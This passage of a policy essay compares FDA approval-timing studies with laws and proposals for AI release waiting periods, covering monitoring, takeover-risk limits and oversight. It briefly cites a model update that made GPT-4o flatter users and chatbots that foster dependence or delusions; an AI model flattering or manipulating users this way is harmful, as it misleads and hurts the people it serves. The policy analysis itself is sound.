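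Trials can also miss harms because they measure a stand-in for what matters. Under accelerated approval, for example, the FDA may accept evidence that a tumour has shrunk without waiting to see whether patients live longer. In Downing's data, safety events were 2.2 times as frequent among drugs approved this way. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, though mostly by adding ordinary warnings to the label. An AI developer that uses scripted conversations to judge whether its chatbot makes people dependent also relies on a stand-in.

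Better monitoring may shorten the time between a drug's approval and the first safety action. A 2007 law expanded the FDA's monitoring of drugs already on sale and its power to require further studies. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After the US Food and Drug*, compared drugs approved before and after the law took effect. Among drugs that needed a safety action within five years, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. But they found no statistically significant difference in timing across all 560 drugs, so the law's effect remains uncertain.

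### What deadlines do to a review

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and the FDA has promised in return to decide on most applications by a deadline. From 1997, the deadline was ten months for most drugs and six months for those that offered a significant improvement.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have severe safety problems later. The original rates were 14 per cent for these drugs and 3 per cent for others. The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*, Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had left out four or five boxed warnings, but replied that the FDA's own records were missing others. The corrected rates were 15 per cent of 88 drugs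 approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others. The rate for drugs approved near a deadline was therefore three times the rate for the others, down from nearly five times. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors can change the rates considerably.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the analysis with more years of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). The deadlines clearly affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, just before its deadline, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the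 odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply that this analysis also contains errors and omits obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting these problems, they find no statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had already defended the agency in 2008. But Downing and colleagues later found 1.9 times as many safety events among drugs approved near a deadline (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that approvals around the world also surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that these drugs have more adverse effects. The link is therefore probably real, though smaller than Carpenter and his co-authors first reported.

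Haste is only one possible explanation. Reviewers can approve a drug with clear evidence early, so they may leave the doubtful ones until the deadline. Downing's data fit this account, since drugs approved in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule it out by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved after a similar time before deadlines existed, and the link remained. But doubtful drugs do seem to take longer. In Doernberg and colleagues' newer data, drugs that spent more than 400 days in review needed their first safety action sooner than others did. These patterns don't show that long reviews make drugs dangerous or that a short review is enough.

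A deadline limits how long the regulator may take, while a minimum observation window limits how soon a company may go ahead. The deadline studies are a warning about laws that would give an AI regulator, say, 90 days to object to a model, after which the developer could release it. They are not evidence against making developers wait.

### What waiting costs patients

American drug law once had a time limit of that kind. Until 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug if its maker had not shown it to be safe. Congress then removed the limit, required proof of effectiveness as well as safety, and gave the FDA control over how companies test drugs.

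Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared drug introductions before and after the law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a model to earlier drug sales and spending on doctors. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the law, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing effective drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

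Peltzman's model is based on only 15 years of data, but a comparison with Britain also suggests a large effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. That is a relative fall of 54 per cent, while Peltzman's model implies a fall of 66 per cent for 1966 to 1971. He argues that 54 per cent is too low, because the American law also discouraged British companies that hoped to sell in the United States.

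His calculation leaves out any effect on drug safety, so it can't show whether the law was worthwhile overall. It also combines the effect of delay with the effect of costly proof. A minimum interval between AI releases would add much less expense than a proof requirement, because the developer could keep selling its current model and would not have to pay for a trial. Users could also still get a postponed model's improvements later, whereas patients may never get a drug that a company doesn't develop.

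The fees and deadlines of 1992 let economists study delay more directly. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that faster access was worth the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that turned out to be unsafe led to the loss of at most about 56,000. They published a later version in 2008 as *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*.

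Philipson and colleagues calculated the life-years gained by converting an economic benefit into health, not by counting patients who lived longer. They inflated the loss by blaming every safety withdrawal since 1992 on the new system and assuming that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. But they counted only withdrawn drugs. In Downing's later sample, companies withdrew three drugs while the FDA issued 61 boxed warnings, so much of the harm may come from drugs that stay on sale. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) estimates the same trade-off in money, with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a loss of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. If the lowest gain and the highest loss are right, the gain from faster review barely exceeded the loss.

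The companies' fees also paid for more reviewers, so the FDA could finish reviews sooner without necessarily doing less work. An AI regulator with enough staff could shorten a pre-release hold in the same way, but extra staff would not make slow harms appear any sooner.

People lose a lot from a delay when the new product is much better than what they already have. *Peltzman Revisited* describes the net benefits of the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 as unprecedented. Users usually lose much less when an AI model is postponed, because they keep the old one, which served the developers in Hua's study almost as well. They would lose more if the delayed model sharply improved medical diagnosis.

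### Nobody may sell early

While a company waits for a drug to be approved, patients cannot legally switch to a rival's unapproved drug in the same country, because the rival cannot sell its drug before approval either. Patients take an older approved drug or go without treatment. In the break-even calculation, the share of users who move to a rival's unreviewed product is therefore close to zero, and the main harm from waiting is the treatment that patients miss.

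Drug companies still compete to be first. Each drug has its own timetable, so a company that starts its trials earlier can enter the market earlier, but it can't get ahead by skipping them. Patents also protect its profits by barring rivals from copying the drug. An AI developer has weaker protection while it waits, because a rival can independently build a model with the same abilities.

Even when a regulator must approve a product, competition may affect what the company tells the regulator. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, about this software. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants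 to Slow Down AI Research* attributes Boeing's decision to hide the plane's limitations to pressure to catch up with Airbus. The article offers no evidence of this motive, but it is plausible because the FAA decided how much training MAX pilots needed, and airlines save money when a new aircraft requires little retraining.

A longer review might not have uncovered the deception. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty with slow harms, because most of the evidence is in conversations that the developer stores. A developer that chose which conversations to share could wait the full 26 weeks and still report that it had seen no harm. The regulator would need its own access to the records, and perhaps direct contact with users.

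### Products that change and cross borders

A company can't freely alter a drug while the FDA reviews it, which is where Qi got the idea of a frozen model. The drug usually stays the same for years afterwards, so a harm that doctors recognise after 4.2 years is still relevant to the patients taking it. The median FDA review in Downing's sample took 311 days. If AI models went through reviews of that length one at a time, OpenAI would have finished five better models before the regulator approved the first, and the public would always be using old technology. A minimum interval between releases suits slow harms better, but drug approval isn't a precedent for one, because the FDA doesn't make a company wait a fixed time between drugs.

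A national waiting period is easier to enforce for drugs than for AI. The FDA often approves a drug before its European counterpart does, so patients in one country may have to wait for a drug that is already on sale in another. Most do wait, because they need a prescription and someone has to ship the pills, whereas a chatbot user only needs an internet connection. A national rule on AI releases could bind foreign companies that sell openly in the country, and large businesses would probably obey it, but individuals could still use a foreign service or download an open-weight model. Developers that wait could then lose users to those that don't, a shift that drug law mostly prevents.

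## Laws, agreements and proposals for a common waiting period

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China requires developers to observe a publicly released model for a minimum period before releasing the next one. A developer may release a model's successor the next day, provided it has done the paperwork for both. Several recent proposals would make developers wait, but mostly before they train a model or use it for research, so users could still get a new model every few weeks.

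### Laws that require reports but no wait

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, but this deadline does not delay the release. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

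Developers can show that they comply with European rules by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories agree to write a safety report on each new model around the time of its release, monitor the model afterwards, and update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. The risks they agree to assess include harmful manipulation. Developers therefore have to monitor their models after release, but they don't have to wait for the results before releasing the next one.

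California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it comes out. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. This definition excludes small harms spread across many users, such as a million people each growing a little more dependent on a chatbot. Another Californian law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots and, for example, makes them remind children to take breaks. Neither law delays the release of new models.

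New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the laws in all three states as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported them because it was not yet clear what form the dangers would take, and a law written too early might have missed the important ones.

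China comes closest to requiring a wait before release. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public an AI service capable of shaping opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules set no fixed waiting period, so the company must wait until officials are satisfied. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone 168 days later, on 31 August, when regulators cleared the first group of chatbots. This is a poor guide to the usual wait because officials were still writing the rules for most of that time.

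The Chinese tests mainly check whether a model produces banned or discriminatory content, and a developer can run them without any ordinary users. Registration hasn't stopped Chinese companies from releasing models quickly, with 16 launches in September 2026. The rules cover only services offered to the public in China, so a company can publish a model's parameters or sell access abroad without waiting for registration.

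### The American plan and the White House Accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test their most powerful models before release. Participation is voluntary, and a clause quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The National Security Agency sets the threshold for coverage using a classified test of hacking ability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

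The government gets access for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is a maximum, like the FDA's deadlines, so a developer that gave access for only three days would apparently still be taking part. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the period comes before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who may then have it for some time before the public does.

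*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. Three people familiar with the framework said it would not cover open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models but, unlike them, cannot be recalled if a test was too short.

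The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord mentions hacking and biological and chemical threats but sets no waiting period. Its signatories concede that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

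| Measure | Who is covered | Wait | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training calculations | None | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | None, but a report is due by the day of release | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None | State officials |
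| China's registration rules | Services for the Chinese public that could shape opinion | Until approval, with no fixed length | The Cyberspace Administration of China |
| US vetting plan (voluntary) | Closed models above a classified threshold | At most 30 days, before release to partners | The National Security Agency and other agencies |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six companies | None | Each company's own team, board and outside auditor |

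### What the proposals would delay

The best-known proposal, and one of the oldest, is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. None of the leading laboratories announced such a pause.

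"Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed a six-month pause that would have been fairly well suited to detecting slow harms, although that was not its purpose. GPT-4 had just come out, and the public would have kept using it for those six months while developers held off on training more powerful models.

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", is much vaguer and doesn't specify who should wait or for how long. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dean Ball, a signatory quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". At that rate, developers might release models more often than they do now.

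AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers detailed but tentative proposals, based on less than a week's work. The first step is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. It could then relax this to about 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, with the results published, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Instead of setting these shares, it could let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last option is a legal limit on the risk each company runs, as estimated by outside assessors.

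OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits among themselves. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers commit not to cross certain capability levels until they can monitor their models well enough. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed also limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they argued for common standards partly because OpenAI's own pause in September had hurt it competitively.

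In June 2026, Amodei wanted an AI regulator similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. His September essay asked companies to admit outside evaluators and asked governments to help set the pace. In November he set out five principles for a law, which Diario TI summarises. Frontier companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new model or use it internally. Public agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees, and companies could not train or release models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

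The remaining principle is the 60- to 90-day wait, during which a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei calls this approach "promising" because it would keep AI from speeding up its own development beyond anyone's control.

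### Why this wait would not reveal slow harms

The wait applies only to the company's own researchers, so the law would not require anyone to leave time to study a model's effects on the public.

Suppose a waiting period starts when a model finishes training, and the company releases each model eight weeks later. The table shows how long the public would have used the model before it could help build a successor. The last column shows how far the model would then be behind the newest one if models kept gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

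| Wait | Public use by the end of the wait | Points behind the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | None | 0.5 |
| 60 days | Less than a week | 2.3 |
| 90 days | 5 weeks | 3.5 |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | 31 weeks | 10.5 |

After 90 days, a harm that takes 26 weeks to recognise would still be 21 weeks from discovery. Only the nine-month wait is long enough to detect it. AI Futures Project notes that under this rule the public would probably get a model before the company used it for research, the reverse of what usually happens now. But the rule would seriously handicap the researchers, because their assistant would be further behind the newest model than GPT-5 is behind GPT-5.5.

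Even nine months of public use would protect people only if someone studied the users, and only if the fault passed from one model to the next through the research that the old model did. Dependence on a chatbot could arise more simply, from a company training its models to give answers that users rate highly. Each new model may then learn to please users in the same way, whichever model wrote the code. The company could build the successor with an older assistant and release it on time, and it would still have the same fault.

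Some failures show up only in real use. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss self-driving cars, whose developers must wait for problems to occur on the road before they can learn from them. Keeping the cars off the road for another sixty days would not help much. Amodei's proposed tests also concern dangers in areas such as biology, hacking and loss of control, so a regulator applying them would not be looking for loneliness or lost skills.

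Amodei designed the proposal for a different danger, so this is not a defect in it. If AI systems start building their successors, a few months to study a new model first may matter far more than a study of chatbot users. But a legislature that passed the proposal would still have to deal with slow harms. That would require a minimum interval between public releases, which none of these proposals includes.

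### Would an agreement between rivals be legal?

An agreement between competitors about when to release their products looks a lot like a cartel to a competition lawyer. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing among themselves when to install pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding over how well their diesel cars would clean exhaust gases.

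The carmakers held back something good for the public, while AI developers would be holding back something that may be dangerous, but American courts might not give that difference much weight. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, even though the association argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. Encouragement from the White House may not help either, because in 1940 the Court refused to accept officials' tacit approval as an excuse for price fixing by oil companies.

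OpenAI's plan is more vulnerable to this objection because it relies on an agreement between laboratories and, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, gives governments no specific role. The companies could probably still agree on how to measure capability or test for a danger, as companies in other industries can, but agreeing that nobody will release a model before June would be much riskier.

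Antitrust law is a good reason to prefer legislation to private agreements between rivals, but it gives little reason to oppose waiting itself. Congress could impose a waiting period without any agreement between companies, and American law lets companies lobby for one together. A single company can also choose to wait on its own.

### Who would check

Outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was observing a waiting period before internal use. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, makes this complaint about Anthropic's voluntary measures. It argues that nobody outside the company saw the original date for its next training run or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work under its 14-day rule.

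The same post mentions one partial check. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October in its share-listing prospectus, where a false statement could get it into legal trouble. But a prospectus is a very indirect way to police a training schedule.

Embedded evaluators could do better, because a company's computers record which model did which task, and an evaluator with an employee's access could look for a new model working on its successor. The exemption for safety work would be the hardest part to enforce, since much research makes models both safer and more capable. AI Futures Project would drop such exemptions if they made the rule too easy to evade. It also suggests requiring companies to publish their safety research, because a company would gain little from disguising capability research as safety work if its rivals could read the results.

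A minimum interval between public releases would be far easier to check. Anyone with an account can see a new release, and rivals would have good reason to report an early one. The rule would therefore need the fewest inspectors, and it is also the best suited to slow harms. Inspectors would still have to check that someone used the interval to look for harm and that the company disclosed unwelcome findings.

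An international waiting period would require a way to check compliance across countries. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in 2025 that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could monitor for unsafe AI projects. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because they track uranium, a physical material that can't be copied the way a model can.

### China and developers elsewhere

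Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) mocks the idea that China would adopt Amodei's speed limit too. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If American companies stopped all progress for 90 days, they would lose a quarter to half of that lead. His rule would reduce the lead by less each time, because companies could keep working with older models, but it would apply again to every much more capable model.

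AI Futures Project says that American restraint would also slow China, to the extent that Chinese companies imitate American models or steal American methods. Amodei would also tighten chip export controls and limit China's remote use of data centres. These measures at least partly protect the American lead, but may also make China less willing to agree to a common wait.

China has shown some interest in common rules, though not in a slower pace. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and published a plan that calls for shared safety standards and wider access to AI. Chinese leaders have little reason to accept a pause that keeps their companies permanently six months behind. They might be more willing to accept a limit on everyone's most capable models, since it would let the companies that are behind catch up.

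A minimum interval between releases would affect American competition with China more in products than in research. An American laboratory could keep developing models at full speed during a 26-week interval, so the United States need not lose its technical lead. But the laboratory's model on sale would be 26 weeks old by the end, and a Chinese company six months behind would by then be offering something about as good. This would matter less in the United States if American law applied the interval to every company selling there, as the EU's Act applies to foreign developers, but American companies would still lose some of their advantage in other countries.

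The United States could make its own rule depend on what China does. AI Futures Project suggests tightening its proposed risk limit if China regulates in a similar way, and loosening it if China speeds up. This has the same weakness as OpenAI's exception for careless rivals, because a government that wanted an excuse to loosen the rule could usually find one.

### Who gains and who loses

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that regulating frontier laboratories would let the incumbents write the rules and "close the club behind them". Freedom Bunker also quotes his complaint that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop AI.

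Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would be exempt until it became one. Such a wait would slow the leaders and give their challengers time to catch up. But the need for evaluators and lawyers would favor the leaders, since a company with tens of billions in revenue can easily afford them. A simple waiting rule would probably protect incumbents less than a complicated testing regime. Still, the suspicion about motives is reasonable. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that an Anthropic draft law that became known in October would have overridden state laws, whereas the proposal in Amodei's November essay would let states go further than Congress.

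The concern about officials is harder to answer, because even under the voluntary American plan, the government helps choose which partners get a model first. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that this could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it was suing to overturn the Defense Department's recent decision to label it a supply chain risk. The same fixed wait for every company gives officials less room to single one out than a power to decide when each has done enough.

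Users would go without the benefits of a new model while they waited for it. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would have little direct effect on them, because the company could still release the model. A 26-week interval would affect them more, and the loss would be worst where a new model could save lives. A legislature could give hospitals or researchers early access, but this would cause more disputes about who qualifies. It would also have to let companies fix dangerous faults immediately, because people should not have to keep using a model that encourages delusions just so that researchers can study it.

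### When an update is a new model

If a law exempts fixes from the waiting period, developers can call a new model a fix. The EU has already faced a version of this problem. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large pretraining run as a single model. That definition makes sense for paperwork, but if a waiting period used it, a company could release a much better chatbot every month as long as it started from the same base.

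California's definition is broader, because SB 53 also covers a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the law doesn't specify how much modification is substantial. A threshold based on capability scores could miss harmful changes in behavior. For example, if a regulator exempted any update that raised a score by less than a point, the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would probably have been exempt, because more flattery doesn't make a model better at tasks such as mathematics.

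The rule would also have to cover changes in how the model treats people. It could let companies make only the fixes that an evaluator confirms are needed for safety or security, and require them to save all other changes for the next release. This would annoy developers, who now adjust their products constantly, and evaluators might take longer to approve a fix than developers took to write it. But without a limit like this, the public would not be using the same model for 26 weeks.

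### A fixed date or a finding

All of these waits could end either on a fixed date or when the developer has produced certain evidence. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days depends mainly on the date. OpenAI's limits depend on evidence, because developers would stop at each one until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone".

OpenAI would set its limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

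exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N).

If a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of a half, a quarter and an eighth, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing each time between four equally likely tokens. A lower score is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, but companies divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Diario TI reports that Pachocki also admits perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests. It could help to decide who must wait, but it doesn't measure whether users are coming to harm.

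For slow harms, a rule would have to state evidence about people. Suppose that 10 per cent of people become seriously lonely in any six months, and a chatbot raises this to 11 per cent among its users. The number of people that researchers must follow in each group, users and comparable non-users, is about

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89)/(0.01)² ≈ 14,700

if they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A company with a hundred million users could find 14,700 of them in an afternoon, though it would have more trouble with the non-users. It would still need six months to see what happened to them. An evidence-based wait for this harm therefore includes a fixed minimum, however rich or clever the company is.

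The rule for unclear evidence affects how carefully developers look for harm. If a developer may release a model unless someone finds harm, it benefits from not looking hard. If it must first show that the harm is below some level, it has a reason to run the study, but also a reason to choose the measure of loneliness that gives the best result. An independent group could set the measure and the number of participants before the study starts, as researchers often do in drug trials.

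Evidence-based waits can also permit a lot of risk. AI Futures Project imagines a legal limit of about 1 per cent a month on each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies at the limit, the total risk reaches 40 per cent in 17 months. The group admits that this is enormous compared with the one in a billion per flight-hour that American regulators allow for a catastrophic aircraft failure. In its example, whose numbers are only illustrative, the risk without any such regime is 75 per cent. The group prefers a risk limit in principle because, unlike a fixed delay, it rewards companies for making their models safer. But it expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates, and thinks a fixed rule would hold up better under an incompetent or malicious government.

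A regulator could combine the two by setting a minimum length and allowing an extension if the evidence was still unclear. Nobody knows the right length yet, and a mature science of AI risk could be decades away. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should therefore start with rough safety commitments and revise them often. A legislature could likewise begin with a 26-week waiting period for products that people use for companionship, where slow harms seem most likely, and change the length once the first few studies had shown how long such harms take to appear.
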